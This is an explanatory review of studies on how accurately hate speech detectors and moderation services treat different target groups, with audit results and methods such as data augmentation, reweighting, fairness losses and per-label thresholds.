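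The stated reasons may also differ from what produced the decisions. The researchers treat them as evidence of a model's stated standard, which still matters if a moderator reads the reasons.

The researchers tested whether telling the models that sex is a protected characteristic would reduce the gap for women. They added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics. Hy4's gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. GLM's gap hardly changed.

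The definition, which lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, made Hy4 worse at detecting attacks on immigrants. Hy4's excess false-negative rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 attacks it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition didn't list immigrants. This is arguably a flaw in HateCheck, which labels attacks on immigrants as hateful under a definition that omits them. A developer who puts a definition in a prompt should check that it names every group the detector is meant to cover.

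False-positive rates differed much less between groups when the sentences differed only in the group named. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of all harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, its excess false-positive rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points. Most of the original gap arose because HateCheck uses reclaimed slurs unevenly across groups. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 quotations that challenge hate speech, but these errors were spread evenly across the groups.

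Sending uncertain cases to human moderators wouldn't remove the gap for women, because the models were about as confident in their errors on women as in their errors on other groups.

The sentences are synthetic and in English, and they lack the sarcasm, images and surrounding conversation of real posts. All four models come from Chinese providers, so the results may not apply to Claude, Gemini or GPT. The researchers also tried only one alternative prompt. The audit is good evidence that changing the target group can change a model's decision, but it can't show how many attacks on women a platform would miss.

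### Commercial moderation services

Many websites send posts to commercial moderation services, which return scores for hate, threats and other categories. Hartmann and colleagues audited five such services between March and August 2024, with more than five million queries and posts from four datasets. The table shows results for two of the datasets, ToxiGen, which contains mostly implicit, machine-generated posts, and HateXplain, which contains short, explicit posts by people.

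| Service | ToxiGen: attacks missed | ToxiGen: false alarms | HateXplain: attacks missed | HateXplain: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

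The 33.2% figure for the share of hateful posts that OpenAI missed on ToxiGen looks wrong. Its accuracy was 70.3% and half the posts were hateful, so with a false alarm rate of 5.6% it must have missed about 54% of them.

The same service can look far too lenient on one dataset and far too strict on the other. Perspective missed three quarters of the attacks in ToxiGen because it scored most polite-sounding hate below the threshold. It still usually scored hateful posts above harmless ones, with a ROC AUC of 82.9%.

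Hartmann and colleagues compared eight target groups using a *pinned* AUC. They mixed each group's posts with an equal number of random posts from the whole dataset and measured how well the service ranked hateful posts above harmless ones. Across services and datasets, the results were best for women, followed by Black people, and notably worse for LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people. However, the order varied by service. On ToxiGen, women had Perspective's highest score (90%) but OpenAI's lowest (82%).

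Google's service had the worst single result. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen posts about Jews, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless.

Hartmann and colleagues also tested how scores changed when they replaced a word for a marginalised group with one for the corresponding dominant group. They compared 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with words for gay people scored on average 0.24 higher than the same sentences with the dominant term. For the broader label "LGBTQ+", the difference was only 0.05. Sentences with words for Latinos mostly scored slightly lower than the same sentences with words for white people. The differences were larger on harmless sentences than on hateful ones, where the insult had already raised the score. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

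This may be consistent with the finding that false-alarm gaps nearly vanish on identical sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* counted only decisions, and a score can rise by 0.24 without crossing the decision threshold. The paper also tested newer language models, which may depend less on single words.

Hartmann and colleagues masked parts of the misclassified posts and checked how the scores changed, to see which words drove the errors. Words such as "gay", "Jews" and "Muslim" contributed heavily to false alarms, and positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" contributed to misses. Services that rely on group names will also miss attacks that describe a group without naming it. In a sample of missed posts, 19% to 28% contained implicit hate.

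Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, measured disagreement between systems rather than errors. They combined groups and hostile phrases into more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups, then scored them with seven systems, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and GPT-4o. The systems gave markedly different scores to identical sentences. They agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about economic class and education, which many hate speech policies leave out. Disagreement doesn't show which system is right, but it means that how well poor people are protected depends heavily on which system a website uses.

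Several of the products that Hartmann and colleagues tested have since been replaced or are about to close:

- **Perspective** closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day, and many researchers used its scores as a yardstick for toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, draw lessons from its closure for research that needs such tools.
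- **Azure Content Moderator** was already outdated when the audit began. Microsoft deprecated it in February 2024 and will retire it on March 15, 2027. Its replacement is Azure AI Content Safety.
- **OpenAI's** older text-only models went offline in October 2025. Their successor, omni-moderation, builds on GPT-4o, and OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes it as more accurate, especially in languages other than English. It came out in September 2024, a month after the audit ended.
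- **Amazon Comprehend** still offers toxicity detection. Amazon closed three other features to new customers in 2026, but AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* confirms that the rest remain available.

The audit therefore can't show how well the replacements from Microsoft and OpenAI treat each group.

### Language models and real posts

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with one to 32 billion parameters. The study selected 666 hateful and 666 harmless posts for each of ten groups from a collection that Yoder and colleagues had gathered from existing datasets. The prompt named the group, and the model had to decide whether the post was hate speech against that group.

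The eight models' average AUC was lowest for women (0.57), Black people (0.58), Muslims (0.59) and white people (0.59). It was highest for LGBTQ+ people (0.69) and Christians (0.67). Random guessing would score 0.5, so the models were poor for every group and barely useful for women. Each model had its lowest AUC on either women or Black people.

Gemma's largest version found 96% of the attacks on LGBTQ+ people but only 59% of those on women, with similar precision for the two groups (59% and 56%). Because half the posts were harmless, the false-positive rate equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision. By this formula, the model also wrongly flagged more of the harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people (about 67%) than of those about women (about 46%).

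*Rating the Raters* covers stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nine models answered the ten questions of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus about 5,990 comments. The researchers placed the answers on the scale derived from human annotations, using the statistical model that separates a comment's hatefulness from the rater's severity. They added a term for each pairing of language model and target group, which shows whether the language model rates comments about that group as more or less hateful than its general severity would predict.

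Of the 126 pairings of model and target group, 82 showed a statistically significant difference. All nine models were more likely to identify hate in comments targeting Muslims, and most were more likely to identify it in comments targeting Jews. They were generally less likely to identify it in comments targeting gay people. The more capable models tended to identify less hate than expected in comments targeting Black people, and the less capable ones more. These differences are relative to human ratings, so they don't prove the models are wrong. For example, the annotators may have judged comments about Muslims too leniently.

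*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, on HateBenchSet. This dataset contains 7,838 texts that language models wrote about 34 groups.

| Characteristic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 94.7 | 85.1 | 89.6 |
| Origin | 93.4 | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Disability | 89.4 | 81.2 | 85.1 |
| Gender | 92.4 | 77.3 | 84.2 |
| Race | 87.7 | 79.5 | 83.4 |
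| Sexuality | 84.4 | 73.0 | 78.3 |

Differences within a characteristic can be larger. Llama Guard's F1 was 92.8 for Christians and 63.5 for straight people, the lowest of any group. The low scores for straight people and men (73.8) suggest that it has difficulty with attacks on dominant groups, but the high score for Christians doesn't fit that pattern.

### Why the rankings differ

| Audit | Test posts | Measure | Worst result | Best result |
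|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Sentence, Different Construct* | Identical template sentences | Excess missed attacks | Women | No consistent group |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Four datasets | Pinned AUC | LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people | Women |
| Debevc and colleagues | Posts from existing datasets | AUC within each group | Women | LGBTQ+ people |
| Zhang and colleagues | Machine-written text | F1 | Straight people | Christians |

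Hartmann et al. and Debevc et al. rank detection accuracy for women and LGBTQ+ people in nearly opposite positions. They tested different software on different posts, but the accuracy measure probably contributes too. Suppose a detector adds 0.24 to the score of every post that mentions gay people. The order of these posts stays the same, so the AUC within the group is unaffected. But some harmless posts about gay people now score higher than hateful posts about other groups, which lowers the pinned AUC. The word "women" appears in so many ordinary posts that it probably shifts scores less. A detector can therefore have a good pinned AUC for women even if it is bad at telling hateful posts about them from harmless ones.

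F1 also depends on how many of a group's posts are hateful. Llama Guard does slightly better on gender than on race by F1, but slightly worse by recall.

At a threshold of 0.5, Gemma caught nearly all attacks on LGBTQ+ people, largely because it flagged most posts about them, hateful or not. A higher threshold would have reduced both its lead in recall and its false alarms.

Sometimes the detector alone explains why results for a group differ. When *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* used GPT-5-mini to label HateBenchSet, the model's F1 for men was 91.5, one of its highest, although men were among Llama Guard's weakest groups on the same posts. GPT-5-mini did worst on Asian people (75.4), Black people (76.1) and non-binary people (77.1). The researchers also used GPT-5-mini instead of human annotators to label 16,524 newly generated texts, so its errors would have affected every other detector's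 scores on those texts.

Two patterns recur across different tests. Detectors tend to miss attacks on women, from the BERT classifiers of 2021 to the small open models of 2026. They also tend to flag harmless posts about gay people, as Gemma's false alarms and the swap test showed. In the HateBench replication, only 15% of the posts about gay people that Perspective flagged were hateful.

### When group members write the posts

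Dialect, like reclaimed slurs, is one reason detectors raise false alarms against the people they are supposed to protect. Many Black Americans write in African American English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding by Sap and colleagues that markers of this dialect correlated more strongly with hate speech labels than markers of white-aligned English did.

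In the audit, two coders read a random 5% of the services' errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain, including 928 false alarms. The table gives the share of each service's false alarms that had a particular cause.

| Cause of the false alarm | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Reclaimed language | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
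| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Description that mentions a group | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |

These shares can't show which service treats dialect best. Google's 1% is low only because its service raised so many other false alarms, including many on plain descriptions. Measuring the risk to speakers would require comparable samples of harmless posts in the dialect and in standard English. The coders thought that 13% of Perspective's apparent false alarms and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful, so some of the errors were in the datasets' labels.

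Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) examined race and gender together in *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*. They used software to estimate the race, gender and party affiliation of the people who wrote 99,996 tweets in a widely used dataset. Tweets attributed to African Americans were up to 3.7 times as likely to be labeled "abusive" as other tweets. Tweets attributed to African American men were up to 77% more likely to be labeled "hateful". A study of race alone would not have shown that the second effect concerned men in particular.

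Kim and colleagues measured bias in training data rather than in a detector, since the labels came from human annotators. A classifier trained on those labels would probably learn the same pattern. But they estimated race and gender automatically, and without reading the tweets it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the annotators and how much from what people wrote.

The recent audits provide little evidence about such combinations, even for the targets of posts. HateCheck fills each template with one group at a time. Debevc and colleagues assigned every post with several targets to just one of them, and *Rating the Raters* used only comments for which at least 75% of annotators agreed on a single target identity. An attack on Black women would count under one characteristic or be excluded. In an older study by Shah and colleagues, the model did far worse on Black women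 than on Black people in general, which suggests that these methods could hide very large gaps in accuracy.

### How often researchers look for bias

*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

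A study can count as testing for bias even if it compared only a few groups. HateCheck has no templates about poor people. Hartmann and colleagues tested eight groups and Debevc and colleagues tested ten, but neither study included groups defined by class or appearance. Class and appearance account for about a quarter of all target labels in the Argentine corpus.

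## Methods that narrow the gaps between groups

Developers can narrow the gaps by changing the training data, the weight of each error in training, the structure of the model, or the threshold at which it applies a label. Nearly all of these methods require identifying the group a post is about, so they can do little for targets that most label sets leave out, such as poor people.

### More examples of rare targets

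Collecting more posts about a rare target is expensive because annotators have to read many harmless posts to find a few attacks, so researchers often make new examples from the ones they have.

*A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* compares several ways of doing this. Each is meant to expand 1,000 posts from Measuring Hate Speech to about 31,000. *Oversampling* repeats the posts. *Easy data augmentation* makes small random changes to them, replacing a word with a synonym or inserting, swapping or deleting words. In the third method, a language model writes new posts, and a classifier trained on the original 1,000 discards any that it labels differently from what was intended. The table shows F1 for the hateful class, with the best-performing mixture in the last row.

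| Training data | All posts | Sexual orientation | Disability | Age | National origin | Religion | Largest gap between targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts only | 65.2 | 75.6 | 69.8 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 27.1 |
| Oversampling | 65.3 | 78.7 | 73.2 | 55.5 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 23.2 |
| Random word changes | 71.4 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 58.9 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 22.4 |
| Generated posts (T5) | 70.0 | 79.3 | 77.4 | 59.6 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 23.4 |
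| Word changes and generated posts | 72.2 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 62.8 | 22.7 |

Random word changes worked better than generated posts for every target except age. They also take almost no computing, whereas generating the texts for all the experiments took about 500 hours. The gap narrowed by only about five points because the targets that already scored well improved too, and oversampling alone achieved most of that narrowing. The oversampling row is odd, though, because the score rose for all seven targets in the study but hardly changed overall, even though nearly every post has a target.

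The generated posts in the table helped even though two annotators judged none of the ones they checked to be realistic. The added examples probably make the classifier less sensitive to exact wording, but changing words can't teach it a stereotype that is missing from the original 1,000 posts.

To build their PersonaHate dataset, Zhang and colleagues had a language model infer descriptions of likely authors from hateful posts on 4chan. They added general-purpose characters and selected 2,285 characters that differed as much as possible. Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each character expressed positive or negative views of one of 34 groups. Six automatic judges classified each of the 791,283 usable texts, and a text was labeled hateful if at least four classified it that way. The final training set has 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, with almost equal numbers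 for each group.

To test the data, the researchers chose 12 groups for which a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, did badly. They trained the model either on texts about one of these groups or on texts about all 34 groups.

| Training | Average F1 for the 12 groups | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 9.8 | 39.3 |
| About 2,000 texts on the group itself | 55.6 | 37.7 | 73.3 |
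| About 67,000 texts on all groups | 79.9 | 67.1 | 87.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model learns about one group from texts about others, but the amount of data probably explains much of the difference in the table. The model trained on all groups had about 34 times as much data. In a separate experiment with another model, where the training set stayed at 2,000 texts, going from one group to 34 raised the average F1 on four benchmarks only from 70.8 to 72.6. The paper reports a gain of 10.2 points from covering more groups, but that figure compares 2,000 texts about one group with 10,000 texts about 34. Whichever explanation is right, texts about other groups are worth adding when a group has few of its own.

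Generation took 40 hours on a graphics processor and cost about $120 in fees, plus the judges' fees. In a check of 400 texts, the majority vote of three human annotators matched the judges' label on 87%. The labels may still reflect the judges' systematic errors. One judge, Llama Guard 3, is weak at detecting attacks on straight people, and an attack that fewer than four judges recognise is labelled harmless in the training data. Synthetic data can also make a detector worse on real posts. Cardiff-RoBERTa, the best of the existing small detectors in the study, improved slightly on average after training on the synthetic data, but its score on one set of human-written tweets fell from 90.8 to 84.6. The method could also be used to mass-produce hate speech, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

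### Giving rare labels more weight

*Reweighting* leaves the data alone and makes some errors count more in training. With separate weights for true cases and other posts, the standard loss for one label becomes

loss = −w₁ × y log(p) − w₀ × (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Developers often choose weights that give posts targeting a group the same total influence as posts that don't. If 5% of posts target the group, each of them counts 19 times as much as each of the others.

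Giving more weight in training to posts that target the group has nearly the same effect as lowering the threshold. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 posts, of which 10 target the group. Without weights, the model's best output for each is 0.10, far below 0.5. If those 10 posts each have a weight of 19, the best output is 190/(190 + 90) ≈ 0.68, so the model labels all 100. Balanced weights with a threshold of 0.5 lead to the same decisions as using no weights and setting the threshold to the base rate, here 5%. Reweighting adds no computing time, but it raises the number of false alarms, and the outputs are no longer accurate probabilities.

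Balancing the weights for each group's label doesn't guarantee similar results across groups. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues on seven racial groups, even the baseline used these balanced weights, yet its balanced accuracy was 21.9 points higher for Black people than for Native Americans.

### A penalty for unequal errors

Gupta and colleagues wanted the loss itself to favour equal accuracy across groups. Their loss, GAP_multi, adds a penalty to the weighted loss:

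GAP_multi = OE + λ × Σ_(j<k) (CE_j − CE_k)²

CE_j is the weighted loss for group j, and OE, the overall error, is the sum of these losses. The second part is the sum of the squared differences in loss between every pair of groups. Squaring makes one large gap count more than several small ones. λ sets the importance of equality relative to accuracy, and with λ = 0 only OE remains.

Suppose groups A, B and C have losses of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, so OE is 1.30.

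| Pair | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A and C | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 0.14 |

With λ = 0.4, the value the researchers chose for both their datasets, the penalty is 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.056 and the total loss is 1.356.

The penalty looks small, but it changes what the model gains from improving each group. Differentiating the total with respect to one group's loss gives that group's effective weight:

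weight_j = 1 + 2λ × Σ_k (CE_j − CE_k)

This is 1.40 for C, 0.92 for B and 0.68 for A, so a small improvement for C counts about twice as much as the same improvement for A. GAP_multi in effect reweights the groups automatically as their losses change.

A group's weight can also become negative, so that doing worse on that group lowers the overall training loss. With seven groups and λ = 0.4, this happens when the group's loss is more than about 0.21 below the average of the other six.

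Gupta and colleagues compare pairs because they think that distances from the average could hide gaps between individual groups. With squared differences, however, the two methods are equivalent, because the sum over all pairs always equals the number of groups times the sum of squared distances from the average, here 3 × 0.0467 = 0.14. A developer could therefore calculate the penalty without comparing pairs, although comparing them adds little computation. In the paper's timing test, training took longer with GAP_multi (4,401 seconds) than with the weighted loss alone (3,234 seconds), mostly because GAP_multi needed more passes through the data.

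### Results on two datasets

Gupta and colleagues trained target detectors on racial groups in Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Group | Weighted loss only | GAP_multi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Black | 86.9 | 83.9 |
| | Middle Eastern | 84.9 | 83.4 |
| | Latino | 81.1 | 83.5 |
| | Asian | 80.3 | 83.2 |
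| | White | 75.0 | 82.6 |
| | Pacific Islander | 67.9 | 78.3 |
| | Native American | 65.0 | 79.0 |
| HateXplain | Asian | 81.8 | 77.5 |
| | African | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| | Arab | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| | White | 70.9 | 73.7 |
| | Hispanic | 70.8 | 72.3 |

On Measuring Hate Speech, the largest gap fell from 21.9 to 5.5 points and the average rose from 77.3 to 82.0. On HateXplain, the gap fell from 11.0 to 5.2 and the average stayed at 74.7. An older fairness loss, designed mainly to equalize rates of missed cases, narrowed the gaps less, to 11.4 and 7.3 points.

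More than four fifths of the narrowing on Measuring Hate Speech came from a rise in the lowest group score, while about three quarters of the narrowing on HateXplain came from a drop in the highest. On HateXplain, the score for Asian people fell by 4.3 points, and the score for Hispanic people, the worst-served group, rose by 1.5.

Philosophers call this *levelling down* and object that equality is no benefit if it only makes some people worse off. Gupta and colleagues can reply that GAP_multi also does best by the worst-group criterion, since the lowest score rose on both datasets. Hamming loss also fell, from 7.7% to 6.9% on one dataset and from 6.5% to 5.9% on the other.

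This reply would be stronger if raising accuracy for the lowest-scoring groups required lowering it for the highest-scoring ones. In target detection, each label is a separate decision, so a developer could run both models and use the better one for each group. On HateXplain, no group would lose accuracy and the average would rise to 76.0, but the gap would still be 9.5 points. Choosing GAP_multi for every group therefore means accepting lower accuracy for two groups in return for more equal accuracy overall. A researcher comparing how often people target each group might want that, but the comparison requires equal recall, which equal balanced accuracy doesn't ensure.

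The models were also fairly simple. A frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, turned each post into numbers, and only the layers above it learned from the data. A frozen RoBERTa gave similar results on Measuring Hate Speech, where the gap fell from 19.8 to 6.5 points. Fine-tuning the whole model might narrow the original gap by itself, leaving a smaller gap for the penalty to reduce. The experiments cover only race. Gupta and colleagues also didn't test whether fairer target labels lead to fairer decisions about toxicity, one of their main reasons for wanting such labels.

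### Repeated comments in the test data

The results on Measuring Hate Speech may be inflated. Gupta and colleagues describe the corpus as 135,556 posts, but according to the *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, this is the number of rows, each containing one annotator's answers about one comment. There are only 39,565 different comments. The paper's group sizes, such as 22,000 posts for Black people, are therefore probably row counts too.

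After the researchers removed rows without a racial target, 44,816 rows remained for at most 39,565 comments, so some comments must appear more than once. The researchers randomly assigned 70% of the data to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing, but don't mention keeping all the rows for a comment together. If they didn't, a large share of the test comments were also in the training data. When a comment has four rows and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

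A model can then score well partly by memorising comments. Both losses had this advantage, but it may have helped GAP_multi more, because a loss that emphasises rare groups more strongly rewards memorising their few comments.

HateXplain has a fixed split into training and test data, which should prevent this problem even though its 57,687 "posts" are presumably annotations too (Zhang and colleagues count 20,148 posts in the dataset). Its results are therefore more trustworthy, and they show a smaller gap without any gain in average accuracy.

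### Judging toxicity by target

A detector can also process posts about different groups differently. Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Same Same, But Different*, built a model with a shared layer and three branches, one for all posts, one for posts about men and one for posts about women. The shared layer learns what all toxic posts have in common, and the group-specific branches can learn insults aimed at only one group.

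In an ordinary model of this kind, every post has a label for every branch. "I hate men" is labeled toxic in the men's branch and non-toxic in the women's branch, so the women's branch learns to treat "I hate" as harmless. The researchers call this *label contamination*. Their conditional model avoids it by excluding posts only about men from the loss for the women's branch, and vice versa. Posts about both count in both branches.

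They tested the model on online comments, about 15% of which were toxic.

| Model | Toxic posts about men found | Toxic posts about women found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each group | 23.8% | 23.6% | 0.2 |
| Ordinary branches | 4.2% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| Conditional branches | 28.7% | 31.2% | 2.5 |

The conditional model has the largest gap of the three but clearly performs best for both groups, though it still misses about 70% of toxic posts. It has 56% fewer trainable parameters than the separate models.

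The main drawback is that someone has to identify a post's target before the model can choose a branch. Gupta, Lee and colleagues used human labels for this. If a target detector found only 80% of the posts about women, and missed toxic and harmless ones equally often, the women's branch would catch about 25% of the toxic posts instead of 31%. The experiment also covered only two groups, both with thousands of toxic examples. A branch for a rarely attacked group would have much less training data.

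### Targets missing from training

GetFair, the method described in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, is meant for groups with no training examples. It hides the target from the classifier so that the decision depends on how a post describes people rather than which group they belong to.

1. BERT turns the post into a list of numbers.
2. A second network reads the name of the target and produces a filter for it.
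3. The filter removes information about the target from the list.
4. A classifier decides from the filtered list whether the post is hateful.

During training, another network predicts the target from the filtered list, and the filter is adjusted to make those predictions fail. GetFair takes the target's name as a *word embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses, so a new group can get a filter like those of related groups. If a post has several targets, GetFair averages their filters before applying them. Applying the filters separately and combining the results reduced F1 on Measuring Hate Speech from 65.9 to 48.7.

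In one test, the method was trained without posts labelled for religion or sexual orientation. Its false-negative rates for these two targets differed from the overall rate by an average of only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 23 points for another method with almost the same F1. For age and disability, the difference was 1.2 points. A third method had a slightly smaller difference for religion and sexual orientation, 0.36 points, but only half of its decisions were correct. The comparison includes only methods designed for fairness, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be with an ordinary classifier.

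GetFair also assumes that the target of each post is known. Removing information about the target discards useful context, because the same words can be harmless about one group and a familiar insult about another. The filter may help with open threats, which are similar for many groups, but it could make stereotypes harder to recognise.

A few hundred examples make ordinary training possible. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 texts on six newer topics of hate, including ageism, vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Training on them raised Cardiff-RoBERTa's overall F1 from 61.1 to 72.7 and halved the gap between its best and worst topics, from 36 to 18 points.

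### A separate threshold for each label

Changing the thresholds requires no retraining. In the invented example below, a model gives accurate probabilities for a label that applies to 50 of 1,000 posts.

| Threshold | True cases found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | 10 | 50% | 71% | 0.59 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 35 | 30 | 70% | 54% | 0.61 | 83% |
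| 0.05 | 44 | 120 | 88% | 27% | 0.41 | 88% |

Balanced accuracy is highest at a threshold equal to the base rate, 0.05 here, but most of the labels the classifier assigns at that threshold are wrong. F1 is highest at a threshold of about 0.3. Developers have to decide which errors matter before choosing thresholds. They could, for example, set a threshold for each label so that all labels have the same recall.

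Gupta and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every label. On the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, their baseline found only 58% of true cases on average, and its average balanced accuracy implies that it correctly left about 96% of other posts unlabelled. These figures resemble those in the first row of the table and are surprising, because the model's balanced weights should have raised recall much further. Lower thresholds for the rarest groups might therefore have closed part of the 21.9-point gap without a new loss function. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show how much better GAP_multi is than this much simpler remedy.

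Thresholds are least reliable for rare labels. With 25 true cases among the posts kept out of training, an estimated recall of 70% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, compared with about three for 200 cases. For a very rare target, using one threshold for several similar labels may be safer.

Separate thresholds are less straightforward for hate speech detection. The software first has to identify the target, and a platform might then remove a sentence about one group while leaving up an equally hateful sentence about another. That can be the right decision if the model's scores are too low for one group, but it is hard to explain to the person whose post was removed.

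### Prompted language models

Developers who can only prompt a model can't change its training data or loss function. They can change the prompt, but in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, adding a definition that listed sex did not close the gap for women.

Another method is to give the model a persona. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, told Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini to judge posts either as a member of the attacked group or as a member of a majority group. For posts about Muslims, for example, the model answered once as a Muslim and once as a Catholic. The test used 1,200 machine-written posts about six groups. For all six, the persona from the attacked group was more accurate and found more of the hate. It also wrongly flagged more harmless posts, except those about Jews, so part of the effect resembles lowering the threshold for calling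 a post hateful. The results compare the two personas with each other, so they don't show whether either is better than a prompt without a persona. The method also requires identifying the target before choosing a persona.

Switching models may help more than rewriting the prompt, since one of the four models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* had almost no gap for women to begin with. But Debevc and colleagues found that differences between targets were largely the same across eight models from two families, so a larger model from the same developer may not be fairer.

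Developers can also fine-tune open models, which lets them use the training methods above. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on their 540 texts about newer topics, which raised its overall F1 from 61.0 to 76.7. The gap between its best and worst topics fell only from 17.2 to 15.3 points, because the model improved on every topic. GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted without fine-tuning, had an F1 of 85.5 for anti-Asian hate and 39.0 for hate related to masks.
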